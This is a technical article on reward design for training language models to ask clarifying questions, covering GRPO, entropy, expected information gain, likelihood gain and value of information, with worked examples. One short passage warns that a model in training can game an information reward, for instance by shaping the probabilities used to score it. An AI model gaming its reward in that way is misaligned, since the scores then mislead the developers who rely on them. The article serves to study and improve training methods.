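# Information-gain rewards for training language models to ask clarifying questions

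## Why a clarifying question needs a reward of its own

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks its user before acting, because the request leaves open what the user wants. Language models often pick one reading of the request and answer that instead. Developers can change this habit with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a numerical reward makes the better attempts more likely. An information-gain reward is given for the question itself, in proportion to how much the user's reply reduced uncertainty about the user's goal. Developers usually use it alongside a reward for getting the task right.

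Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give an example from financial question answering. The model has a table of a company's deferred tax assets for 2019 and 2018, and the user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" (A loss carryforward is a past loss that a company can set against later taxable profit.) The user wants the figure as of December 31, 2019, which is 73,260, but doesn't mention a year. A model guided only by a prompt asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user replied that the question was about the operating loss carryforward, which the model already knew, and the model answered 131,028, wrongly merging the years. A model that Li and colleagues had trained asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and, once it had the date, gave the right figure.

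Both models asked something, so the difference lies in what they asked. Instructions alone don't reliably produce the better question, or even a question at the right moment. When Li and colleagues told an untrained 7-billion-parameter model always to ask first, its answers scored 0.177 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.312 when it answered straight away. When their prompt left the choice to the model, it asked on 41% of the clear requests and only 33% of the ambiguous ones. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) reports a similar result in a shopping task where the user refers to one object among several. The untrained model asked on 52% of the requests that needed no question and didn't ask on 74% of those that did. Most of its questions were offers to put an item in the cart or to help with something else.

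### A hidden intent and a user who knows it

Training a model to ask questions requires an environment that contains a hidden intent the model can't see, here "the carryforward as of December 31, 2019". The model sees the request, the table and the history of questions and replies. At each turn it either asks another question or commits to a final action, which ends the conversation. The environment scores that action against the hidden intent. In decision theory this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem of making decisions in sequence while part of the situation is hidden.

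The final action can be a number from a table, a flight booking, a program or a call to a company's database. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's task, it is the name of one object, with a reward of +1 if right and −1 if wrong. Each question subtracts 0.1, so asking one raises the expected reward only if it improves the guess enough.

Someone has to answer the model's questions during training, and human volunteers are too slow and expensive. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's GRPO run (described below) made one pass over 11,035 training episodes with four conversations each, or about 44,000 conversations. They could use a simple script to answer because the questions concern a fixed list of eleven attributes. For open-ended questions, researchers use a user simulator, a second language model that is given the hidden intent and plays the user.

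Which questions are rewarded depends on how much the simulator reveals. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as their simulator and gave it the user's real meaning and a set of rules. It must never state a figure from the table. It may supply only the one detail that the question asks about, in under 20 words, and it should respond to a vague question by asking the model to be specific. These rules partly explain the useless reply in the carryforward example, where a patient human might well have volunteered the year. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the purpose of this strictness. If the simulator reveals the goal in reply to any question, a generic question gets as much reward as a precise one, and the model has no reason to learn to ask the precise one.

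Simulators also make mistakes, so a good question can bring in false information. Li and colleagues checked eight ambiguous cases by hand and found that a 7-billion-parameter simulator gave answers that matched the hidden intent in all eight, while a 3-billion-parameter simulator did so in only one. When the hidden intent was the first to the second quarter, the smaller simulator answered "Which period?" with "Fiscal Year 2019".

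Even a competent simulator may be a poor stand-in for people. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a fixed agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of its customer-service conversations with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user, probably because those models are so cooperative and explicit. In *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, models trained on simulated users did better at a guessing game with people, who gave generous hints, than with GPT-4o, which tended to say "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". Results from simulated users, which are most of the results on this subject, could therefore overstate or understate how well a model does with real people.

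### Belief and log-probability

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability it assigns to an answer such as "73,260" is the product of the probabilities of the answer's successive tokens. The model's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, or to the possible intents, given the conversation so far. A program can read off these probabilities, and calling them a belief implies nothing about an inner life.

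Products of many probabilities get very small, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the products into sums. A log-probability is 0 when the model is certain and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Suppose the model initially gives 2019 and 2018 a probability of 0.5 each. The log-probability of 2019 is then ln 0.5, or −0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The reply "as of December 31, 2019" might raise the probability to 0.95 and the log-probability to −0.05, while a reply that only restates the request leaves it at −0.69. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the approach is attractive. The questions that drew these two replies can be told apart right after the reply, before the model has attempted an answer.

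### One reward at the end

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses only an outcome reward, given once at the end of the task, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Most of the work on clarifying questions builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect from each point onwards. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it makes several attempts at the same prompt and compares their rewards.

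If a group of G attempts earns the rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

that is, how far the attempt lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Training then makes every token of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and every token of one with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes small. In a conversation, the usual practice is to treat the whole exchange as one attempt, so each question that the model asked gets the same advantage as the final answer.

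The table gives the advantages for a made-up group of five conversations about the carryforward, both when all five end in a wrong answer and when only the fifth ends in the right one.

| Conversation | Advantage if all five fail | Advantage if only the fifth succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks nothing, merges the years | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2. "Could you provide more context?", merges the years | 0 | −0.5 |
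| 3. "Which period are you asking about?", then reads the wrong row | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4. Asks about the currency, gives the 2018 figure | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5. Asks which period, then a needless question about rounding | 0 | +2 |

In the first case every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every conversation gets an advantage of 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a small constant to the denominator or set the advantage to zero directly.) The model learns nothing from the group. Conversation 3 asked the right question and then misread the table, but training treats it the same as conversation 1, which never asked. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases "honorable failures". *TRCA* (2026) points out that the zero means only that the final results cannot rank the failed attempts, not that the attempts were alike.

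In the second case the model has something to learn from, but training lowers the probability of the good question in conversation 3 by as much as that of the vague one in conversation 2, and it raises the probability of the pointless question about rounding in conversation 5. Over many groups these errors should average out, because conversations that establish the year succeed more often than those that don't. But this requires many conversations, including some that succeed.

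Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that a model's learned habit of asking questions can be fragile. They began GRPO with a model that had already learned, by imitating an ideal questioner, when to ask. In one of five runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more.

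### How often a group teaches nothing

Kong and colleagues tested two small models on three benchmarks and counted the groups of five in which all five final rewards were identical at the start of training. UserGym is Qian and colleagues' suite of eight environments, including travel planning and the guessing game above. In ColBench, from *SWEET-RL* (2025), the model works out a program's requirements with a user and writes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. τ²-Bench consists of customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, in which both the model and the user can change the state of the system.

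| Groups with identical rewards | UserGym | ColBench | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4% | 31.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 34.5% | 81.2% |

Between a third and two fifths of the groups were therefore wasted on the first two benchmarks, and about four fifths on the third. The count doesn't separate groups in which every attempt failed from groups in which every attempt succeeded, but few groups on τ²-Bench can have succeeded entirely, because the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solves only about 12% of the test tasks. If every task were equally hard, about 54% of groups would fail entirely at that rate. The actual figure is 76%, which suggests that the successes cluster on a few easy tasks and that the model hardly ever gets a signal on most of the others.

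These figures come from small models that had not been trained on good conversations before reinforcement learning. A stronger or better-prepared model would fail less consistently on the same tasks, though harder tasks would presumably bring the problem back.

It is harder to say how much the wasted groups hurt training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), a general study of GRPO's efficiency, reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and the model's performance. I would not rely on that number alone, because a model that fails completely on more problems is almost by definition a worse model.

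### Other ways out

A reward for information is one of several remedies. The simplest is to discard groups whose rewards are all equal and draw new prompts to replace them, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does. This keeps each update full of usable examples, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that the groups are discarded only after the conversations have run, so it saves no computation. It also discards the good questions in the failed conversations. Replacing the group's mean with another baseline computed from the group doesn't help either, because equal rewards still give no difference to learn from.

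A finer final score helps. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards the assistant based on how much its final product recovers of the value of the user's unstated details. Two imperfect products then rarely get the same score, and the questions that uncovered more than the group's average get the credit. This works as long as the assistant makes good use of what it has learned when it writes the product. The task must also allow degrees of success, and looking up a single figure in a table allows hardly any.

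Another option is to bring back the value model that GRPO dropped. Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained a small component to estimate, at each turn, whether asking or answering would earn more reward. Without any reward for gaining information, their system averaged a task reward of 0.940, about the same as imitating the ideal questioner (0.938). The setting was easy, with a list of candidate objects and a scripted user who was never wrong.

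In Qian and colleagues' guessing game, a clarifying question earns nothing directly, though it narrows down the answer, and training on the raw turn-by-turn rewards collapsed. They then tried several schemes for an 8-billion-parameter model. Weighting early progress more than late progress in a conversation's total raised the average score from 0.508 to 0.565. With that total, different ways of dividing the credit among turns gave scores between 0.534 and 0.565. Equal shares did best, but this does not settle whether rewarding single turns can help, because all of these schemes redistributed the same task rewards and none measured what a reply revealed. Qian and colleagues note that one such scheme cannot distinguish an insightful question from an irrelevant one, and they call for finer signals that can.

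### What could fill the gap, and what could go wrong

An information reward supplies such a signal from the reply itself. The candidates differ in what they measure:

- the fall in entropy, which is the spread of the belief over possible intents;
- the number of candidates that a reply rules out;
- the rise in the log-probability of the hidden goal, which Deng and colleagues use, or of the correct answer, which Li and colleagues use;
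- the change that a reply makes to the agent's next action, which is Kong and colleagues' choice.

Any of them could tell conversation 3 from conversation 1 in the group that failed.

Each also invites gaming, because a model in training will raise the measured quantity in whatever way is easiest. Deng and colleagues warn that an over-helpful simulator makes this possible. The model can also game the score when it supplies the probabilities used to calculate it, because every update then changes how the score is measured.

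The other danger is that the model learns to gather information but not to complete the task. Kong and colleagues tested this by removing the outcome reward and training on the information reward alone. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.312, compared with 0.455 with both rewards. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.319, compared with 0.481 with both rewards. That was slightly below its score of 0.326 before any training.

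## Ways to measure what an answer tells

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to Anna, and the company has four Annas. The user writes to the first of them most often, so the assistant assigns her a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. It then asks whether the user means the first Anna. By one common measure, a "no" has negative value, while by another it is worth more than three times as much as a "yes".

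### Entropy, and a reply that raises it

Write p(g) for the probability that the belief gives to intent g. The entropy of the belief is

H(p) = −Σ_g p(g) log₂ p(g).

The quantity −log₂ p(g) is large for an unlikely intent and zero for a certain one, and entropy is its average under the belief. If n intents are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n, the highest possible for n intents. The four Annas would have 2 bits if they were equally likely. With the probabilities above they have 0.7 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.36 bits. (Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats.)

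A reply a changes the belief by Bayes' rule,

p(g | a) = p(g) P(a | g) / P(a),

where P(a | g) is the probability that a user who wants g gives reply a, and P(a) is the overall probability of that reply. If users answer truthfully, a "yes" leaves only the first Anna. A "no" removes her and raises each of the others from 0.1 to 0.33.

The realised entropy reduction is H(p) − H(p(· | a)), the entropy before the reply minus the entropy after it. It is 1.36 bits for a "yes". After a "no", three people are equally likely, so the entropy rises from 1.36 to 1.58 bits. The measure is then −0.23 bits (calculated before rounding), even though the assistant has learned that its leading guess was wrong.

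In *Changes in Utility as Information*, the statistician DeGroot rejects the idea that such a reply contains negative information. A reply that spreads the belief out is useful because it shows that the earlier belief was probably concentrated in the wrong place.

The sign of the realised entropy reduction matters in training because GRPO compares attempts at one prompt, and each prompt has one hidden intent. Suppose this reduction is the only reward, and half the attempts ask the question while the other half send the e-mail at once. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the size of the gap between the two halves, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the gap is 1.36 bits or 0.23. Training therefore makes the question more likely when the user means the first Anna, and less likely by the same amount when the user means one of the others, which is when the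 question was most needed.

### Expected information gain

A negative result for one reply doesn't make the question a bad one, since the assistant chose it without knowing the reply. Expected information gain averages over the replies:

EIG(q) = H(p) − Σ_a P(a) H(p(· | a)).

For "Is it the first?" the expected information gain is 1.36 − (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.58) = 0.88 bits. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, combined Shannon's entropy with a prior probability distribution to measure how much information an experiment is expected to provide. The same measure applies to a clarifying question, with the user's answer as the result of the experiment.

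The same quantity can be calculated from the replies instead of the intents. Chi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CLARINET*, a system that asks questions to find a half-remembered book, write it as

EIG(q) = H(A) − Σ_g p(g) H(A | g),

the entropy of the reply A minus the entropy it would still have if the intent were known. Truthful users who know what they want leave nothing in the second term, so the gain is simply how unpredictable the reply is. It follows that a yes/no question can bring at most 1 bit on average, and that it does best when it splits the belief most evenly. "Is it the first?" splits 0.7 from 0.3. "Is it the first or the second?" splits 0.8 from 0.2 and brings 0.72 bits. An open "Which Anna?" would bring all 1.36.

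The second term matters once users make mistakes. If one reply in ten is wrong, the reply to "Is it the first?" becomes harder to predict, and its entropy rises to 0.925 bits. But 0.469 of those bits come from the errors, so the information gain falls to 0.456 bits. A reward based only on how unpredictable replies are would therefore favour confusing questions.

Padmakumar and Mooney (2020), in *Dialog Policy Learning for Joint Clarification and Active Learning Queries*, use a third version of the formula, which sums p(g) P(a | g) log [P(a | g) / P(a)] over every intent and reply. Their system looks for an item of clothing and asks questions such as "Would you like one which is pink?" An image classifier supplies the probability of a "yes" for each candidate. The system uses the formula's result and the entropy as inputs to help it decide whether to ask or guess, but the reward is for guessing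 the right item.

All three versions need a list of intents and the probability of every reply given each intent. Chi and colleagues had a model answer every candidate question for every candidate book. Deng and colleagues consider the calculation intractable for an agent in conversation, where the possible goals and replies are open-ended.

### Likelihood gain

During training the environment knows the hidden intent, which allows a much cheaper measure. Call the true intent g\*. The likelihood gain is

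LG = log p(g\* | a) − log p(g\*).

If the user means the second Anna, a "no" raises her probability from 0.1 to 0.33, and the gain is log₂ (0.33 / 0.1) = 1.74 bits. If the user means the first, a "yes" raises her probability from 0.7 to 1, a gain of 0.51 bits. The reply that increased the entropy now scores highest, because it raised the probability of the person the user meant by the largest factor. A misleading reply can still produce a negative gain. If one reply in ten is wrong and a user who means the first Anna says "no", the probability of the first Anna falls from 0.7 to 0.21, a gain of −1.77 bits.

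Deng and colleagues show by Bayes' rule that the likelihood gain equals log [P(a | g\*) / P(a)], the pointwise mutual information. The gain is large when a reply is much more probable from a user with this goal than from users in general, and zero when any user would have given the same reply. The derivation assumes that asking doesn't change what the user wants.

Their own reward divides the gain by the number of tokens in the text of the goal. In one of their examples, a shop customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers for a specific grey leather pair and use a gift card. Before any question, the average log-probability of a token in that goal was −3.26. One candidate question asked the customer to confirm the exchange. The customer did so somewhat impatiently, and the average fell to −3.32, a reward of −0.05. Another question asked for the payment method. The customer gave the gift card's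 number, and the average rose to −2.62. That reward of 0.65 nats means the geometric mean of the token probabilities nearly doubled.

Dividing by length puts long and short goals on a common scale, but it also makes the reward for a detail depend on the rest of the text. The same gift card number would earn about half as much if the description of the goal were twice as long and nothing else changed. Under exact updating, a confirmation that everyone expected should earn about zero, rather than the small negative reward it received. Deng and colleagues attribute the loss to the extra text, which lengthens the context without adding anything relevant. They welcome the effect because it discourages needless questions, but it measures the scorer's sensitivity to irrelevant text.

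### Why the two averages agree

Likelihood gain is calculated for one true intent and one reply, while expected information gain averages over all possible intents and replies. The two are equal on average if true intents follow the belief distribution and the belief is updated by Bayes' rule.

To prove it, draw the true intent g with probability p(g) and let the user give reply a with probability P(a | g). The average likelihood gain is

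Σ_g Σ_a p(g) P(a | g) [log p(g | a) − log p(g)].

Take the two logarithms separately. For the first, Bayes' rule allows p(g) P(a | g) to be replaced by P(a) p(g | a), which gives

Σ_a P(a) Σ_g p(g | a) log p(g | a) = −Σ_a P(a) H(p(· | a)).

In the second part, the probabilities P(a | g) sum to 1 over the replies, which leaves −Σ_g p(g) log p(g) = H(p). The two parts add up to H(p) − Σ_a P(a) H(p(· | a)), the expected information gain.

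In the example, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits, as before. A training run can therefore sample the expected information gain by scoring only the true goal in each conversation, without listing the alternatives. Deng and colleagues divide the score by the goal's length, which gives short goals more weight, so the average no longer equals the expected information gain unless all goals have the same number of tokens.

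### When the belief is wrong

Each condition can fail. Suppose first that the assistant updates correctly but starts from a miscalibrated belief, and that users in fact mean each of the four Annas equally often. Calculated from the belief, the expected information gain is still 0.88 bits. Calculated from the true frequencies it is 0.81. The average likelihood gain is 0.25 × 0.51 + 0.75 × 1.74 = 1.43 bits, well above both. If r(a) is the true frequency of a reply, the general relation is

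average LG = true EIG + Σ_a r(a) log [r(a) / P(a)].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they match. Here it is 0.62 bits, because the assistant expected a "yes" 70% of the time and got one 25% of the time. So the likelihood gain includes a bonus for questions whose replies correct the assistant's belief. Such corrections are useful, but including the bonus means the reward no longer measures information alone.

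Expected information gain does not capture this benefit when it is calculated from the faulty belief. Suppose the assistant gives the first Anna a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, but users mean the first Anna only half the time. The question's expected information gain is then only 0.19 bits, although its average likelihood gain would be 2.55 bits. An overconfident model that chooses questions by its own expected information gain will therefore ask too few.

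The second condition fails when the update is wrong. If the original probabilities are correct but the assistant responds to a "no" by giving the second Anna a probability of 0.9 and the third and fourth 0.05 each, its entropy drops to 0.57 bits. The average entropy reduction is then 1.19 bits, although a yes/no question can provide at most 1 bit on average. The average likelihood gain falls from 0.88 to 0.48 bits because, after a "no", the assistant favors the wrong person two times in three and halves the probability of the right one. With a calibrated starting belief, a faulty update can only lower the average likelihood gain, whereas false confidence raises the average entropy reduction.

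Chi and colleagues asked randomly chosen questions about the book and updated the belief over the candidates by Bayes' rule, using estimated probabilities. The true book's ranking got worse as replies accumulated, although in theory more information should have helped. They attribute this to compounding errors, since one inaccurate or misread reply can shift the belief so far that later replies hardly correct it. The system did much better when a language model condensed the conversation into a new search query at each turn.

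Chi and colleagues also compared choosing questions by expected information gain with choosing them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new belief and the old. The KL rule picked more yes/no questions and found the book more often. The two measures have the same average over the replies when the probabilities are exact, so the difference presumably comes from how the researchers estimated them, one from a model's token probabilities and the other from the similarity between answers.

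The measurement can also be wrong because the list of possible intents omits the true one. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, warns that information criteria depend on the set of hypotheses being correct and that this may be their main weakness. If the user means an Anna at another company, the assistant can narrow four names to one, gain 1.36 bits, and still write to the wrong person. Scoring the true goal as text requires no list, since a language model gives every text a nonzero probability.

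### Value of information

None of these measures depends on what the assistant will do with the reply. Decision theory starts from the action. Let U(g, d) be the utility, or worth, of action d when the intent is g. The best that the assistant can expect from belief p is

V(p) = max_d Σ_g p(g) U(g, d),

and the value of a question is the expected improvement in that figure:

VOI(q) = Σ_a P(a) V(p(· | a)) − V(p).

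DeGroot notes that Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) called this the expected value of sample information. Without a penalty for asking, this value is never negative if the assistant updates its beliefs correctly, because the assistant could always ignore the reply and act as it would have without asking.

The right recipient has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. Without asking, the assistant picks the first Anna and is right with probability 0.7. If it asks, it is certain after a "yes" and has a one-in-three chance after a "no", so it is right with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8. The question's value is the increase of 0.1. On Khebour and Krishnaswamy's scale of +1 and −1, the value would be 0.2, enough to justify asking despite their penalty of 0.1 for a question.

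DeGroot also splits the value between the replies. Each reply is worth the expected utility of the new best choice minus that of the old choice, both calculated from the belief after the reply. A "yes" is worth 0, because the assistant would have written to the first Anna anyway, and a "no" is worth 0.33.

| "Is it the first?" | "Yes" (probability 0.7) | "No" (probability 0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
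| Entropy reduction, bits | 1.36 | −0.23 | 0.88 |
| Likelihood gain, bits | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| Value, as chance of the right recipient | 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Information and value are more closely related than they appear in the table. DeGroot shows that entropy measures contain an implicit utility. Suppose the assistant has to publish a probability for each Anna instead of sending an e-mail, and its utility is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Its best policy is to publish its actual belief, so V(p) equals −H(p) and the value of a question equals its expected information gain. An information reward therefore treats the assistant as a forecaster, which is a different problem from having to choose one recipient.

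The difference appears when the assistant keeps asking about one Anna after another until it is certain. The table averages over all conversations, including those that end before the later questions.

| Question | Chance of reaching it | Information, bits | Added chance of the right recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it the first?" | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| "Is it the second?" | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
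| "Is it the third?" | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.36 | 0.30 |

Both columns add up to the full amount available. DeGroot proves that this holds for any utility, whereas earlier writers had thought it held only for the entropy measure. But the first question gets more than four times the information credit of the third, even though they contribute equally to success.

The example also gives a reason to measure information. If the assistant may ask only one question, "Is it the first?" and "Is it the second?" both have a value of 0.1, so one-step value doesn't favor either, though the second question brings only 0.47 bits. If the assistant will keep asking until it is certain, it needs 1.5 questions on average when it starts with the first Anna and 2.1 when it starts with the second. Choosing by information gain gives the better opening question here without planning the later ones.

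### Where information and value part

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) applied the decision-theoretic idea to clarifying questions before large language models were in use. In its example, someone on a forum for the Ubuntu operating system wants help configuring environment variables. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question, because the person can answer it and the answer is likely to help. A question about the make of their wifi card is irrelevant. Asking whether they run one exact release and kernel on one type of processor is too specific, since a "no" would rule out very little.

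They ranked each question by

Σ_a P(a | post, q) U(post + a),

the usefulness of the post with each possible answer added, weighted by that answer's probability. They called this the expected value of perfect information, a term that decision theorists usually keep for learning the truth outright (worth 0.3 in the Anna example). The formula doesn't subtract the value of the post as it stands. This makes no difference to a ranking, but it means that the score can't show whether asking is worthwhile at all.

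The utility U was hard to obtain. To estimate it, Rao and Daumé trained a network on about 62,000 forum posts to distinguish the question and answer that followed a post from nine pairs taken from similar posts. U therefore measures how closely a question resembles what people asked, and they acknowledge that many of the other nine questions were good too. When pairs of experts chose the single best of ten questions for a post, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on which questions were acceptable was 0.58.

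The wifi card example suggests a more general point, that information can have no value. Suppose the user in the four Annas example instead asks which city Anna works in, and all four work in Leeds. The belief about who is meant is the same as before, so "Is it the first?" still has an expected information gain of 0.88 bits and the same average likelihood gain. But its value is zero, because the right answer is "Leeds" whatever the user replies.

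This follows from the measure's original purpose. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions, and MacKay describes independence from any later loss function as a distinctive feature of the approach. That independence is convenient for a scientist who doesn't yet know what the data will be used for, but an assistant responding to a request usually knows what it will use the user's answer for.

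A partial remedy is to measure information about the answer instead of the person. The assistant is already certain of "Leeds", so the entropy over answers is zero and no question can reduce it. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* makes a corresponding change to how training data is chosen. It replaces a criterion that counts any information about a model's parameters with one that counts only information that reduces uncertainty about the model's predictions. Li and colleagues reward a clarifying question for raising the likelihood of the correct answer, so the question would get no reward here. Deng and colleagues' reward uses the gain on the text of the goal, so the question could still be rewarded if that text identified the person.

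The remedy doesn't help when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the assistant knows which Anna should get the minutes, but there is a 1% chance that the user wants a confidential item taken out first. Sending the right version has a utility of 1, leaking the item −50, and cutting it needlessly 0. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is to send the full minutes, with an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49. If it asks "Should I take out the confidential item?", it sends the right version every time, so its expected utility is 1. The question is therefore worth 0.51, five times as much as "Is it the first?" was with a utility of 1 for the right recipient and 0 for a wrong one. But its expected information gain is 0.08 bits, less than a tenth of the gain from "Is it the first?"

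A likelihood-gain reward would give this question 6.64 bits in the one conversation in a hundred where the user wants the item removed, and 0.01 bits in each of the others. These figures would be the same whether the penalty for the leak were 5 or 5,000, because the likelihood-gain reward depends only on probabilities. The outcome reward therefore has to include the penalty.

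## Rewards for narrowing the possible intents

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an item and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. If the list of possible items is fixed, a program can calculate exactly how much each answer reveals. Eight equally likely candidates have an entropy of 3 bits. A question with a "yes" answer for four of them gives 1 bit of information, whatever the answer. "Is it the piano?" has a "yes" answer for only one. A "yes" gives 3 bits but has a one in eight chance, and a "no" gives 0.19 bits, so the question gives 0.54 bits on average.

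A simpler reward counts the candidates that an answer rules out.

| How the question splits eight candidates | Expected information gain, bits | Average number ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 4–4 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3–5 | 0.95 | 3.75 |
| 2–6 | 0.81 | 3.00 |
| 1–7 | 0.54 | 1.75 |

The two measures rank these questions in the same order but divide the credit differently over a game. If three questions each halve the list, every one earns 1 bit. Under the count, they earn 4, 2 and 1, so the last question, which identifies the item, gets the least credit.

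Neither total rewards finishing in fewer questions. As with the four Annas, the gains add up to the starting entropy, so every game that ends in certainty earns exactly 3 bits, whether the player halves the list three times or names the items one by one, which takes 4.4 questions on average. If GRPO gives each question the total for its conversation, both strategies get the same reward. Dividing the total by the number of questions doesn't help. Halving then always scores 1, while naming the items one by one averages 1.03, because a lucky first guess earns all 3 bits at once. To make halving score higher, developers have to penalize each question, limit the number of questions or credit each question separately.

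### Guessing games with pictures

Researchers working on dialogue about images tried such rewards before large language models were in use. They usually tested them on GuessWhat?!, a dataset of about 155,000 games in which one player picks an object in a photograph and the other asks yes/no questions to find it. The automated version has three networks: a questioner, an oracle that answers, and a guesser that represents the belief as a probability for each object in the picture.

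Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Asking the Difficult Questions*, added two rewards for individual questions to the reward for a correct final guess. The first is the change in the probability of the right object, so a question that lowers it is penalized. The second depends on how the oracle would answer the question for each object in the picture. If all the answers are the same, the question can't separate the objects and gets no reward. They also made a correct final guess worth more when it took fewer questions. They report that their questioner beat the previous best by a large margin.

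*What Should I Ask?* (Shukla, Elmadjian et al., 2019) rewarded each question by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the guesser's beliefs before and after the answer. A repeated question earned nothing, and the questioner received the sum of these rewards only if the final guess was right. A good question in a lost game therefore earned nothing, as with an outcome reward.

They also worried that an answer could change the belief a great deal and still leave it spread out. So after the first question, they multiplied the divergence by a measure of skewness, meant to favour beliefs concentrated on a few objects. Their formula doesn't quite do this when applied to the objects' probabilities. With eight objects in the picture, the factor is 1.73 when two equally likely objects remain and only 1.13 when the belief has settled on one.

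In *Answerer in Questioner's Mind*, Lee, Heo and Zhang (2018) built a program that selects questions instead of training a questioner to write them. The program used an approximate model of the answerer to calculate the information gain of each available question, then asked the one with the highest gain. It outperformed the comparison systems by a large margin. Calculating information gain explicitly can therefore work better than learning what to ask, at least when the program can list the objects, questions and answers.

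The simulated answerer can distort what the questioner learns. Padmakumar and Mooney note that in games with unrestricted questions, systems often learn to ask "easy" questions that the answering network can handle reliably. An information reward doesn't remove this bias, because a question that the simulator answers badly will receive little reward even if a person could have answered it well.

*Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) applied the idea to language models playing Twenty Questions. Its method samples several questions from the model and calculates the expected information gain of each over the known list of items. It uses these values only to decide which question in a pair is better. It then trains the model by direct preference optimization, which makes the better question more likely and the worse one less likely.

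### When the candidates have to be generated

Users don't list the things they might mean when they send an assistant a spreadsheet of customers and write, "Can you clean this up?" A program can build a list of possible meanings from the model's own guesses.

1. Sample several interpretations of the request from the model, each as a short description of what to do. (If the belief concerns the final answer rather than the intent, sample answers.)
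2. Group the descriptions that mean the same thing.
3. Treat each group's share of the samples as its probability, and compute the entropy. Researchers call this semantic entropy, because it measures the spread over meanings rather than wordings.
4. Ask a question and add the reply to the conversation.
5. Sample, group and compute again. The fall in entropy is the information reward for the question.
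6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the assistant acts.

Here the assistant might ask, "Is the problem with the entries or with how the sheet looks?" The user replies, "The entries. Half our customers are in there twice." The table gives invented results for eight samples taken before the question and eight taken after the reply.

| Interpretation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicate customers | 4 | 7 |
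| Tidy the formatting | 2 | 0 |
| Delete out-of-date entries | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy, bits | 1.50 | 0.54 |

The question earns 0.96 bits. If the user wants the duplicates removed, the belief has moved in the right direction, and the estimated likelihood gain is 0.81 bits (from 4/8 to 7/8). If the user wants the out-of-date entries deleted, the likelihood gain is −1 bit, but entropy still falls by 0.96 bits because it doesn't depend on which interpretation is correct.

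### What a small sample misses

Eight samples can form at most eight groups, so the estimated entropy can't exceed log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however vague the request. Suppose there are 64 equally likely intents and a reply rules out half of them, which provides 1 bit of information. Eight samples from 64 intents have an average entropy of 2.89 bits, and eight from 32 have 2.79, so the average measured gain is only 0.10 bits. The reward is therefore least sensitive at the start of a very open request, when a broad question would help most.

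Small samples also miss rare intents. An intent with a probability of 5% is absent from eight samples about two times in three. In the previous section's example, there was a 1% chance that the user wanted a confidential item removed, and that intent would be absent 92% of the time. Asking about it would then seem to resolve no uncertainty, and a reply that revealed it would usually raise the measured entropy or leave it unchanged.

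Sampling also adds noise to the entropy estimate. When two intents are equally likely, eight samples divide evenly only 27% of the time. They split 6–2 or more unevenly 29% of the time, and the measured entropy is then at most 0.81 bits instead of 1. An uninformative reply can therefore appear informative. Even small errors matter because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If the outcome rewards are identical and no question was better than another, training will favour whichever conversation happened to get the highest measured information gain.

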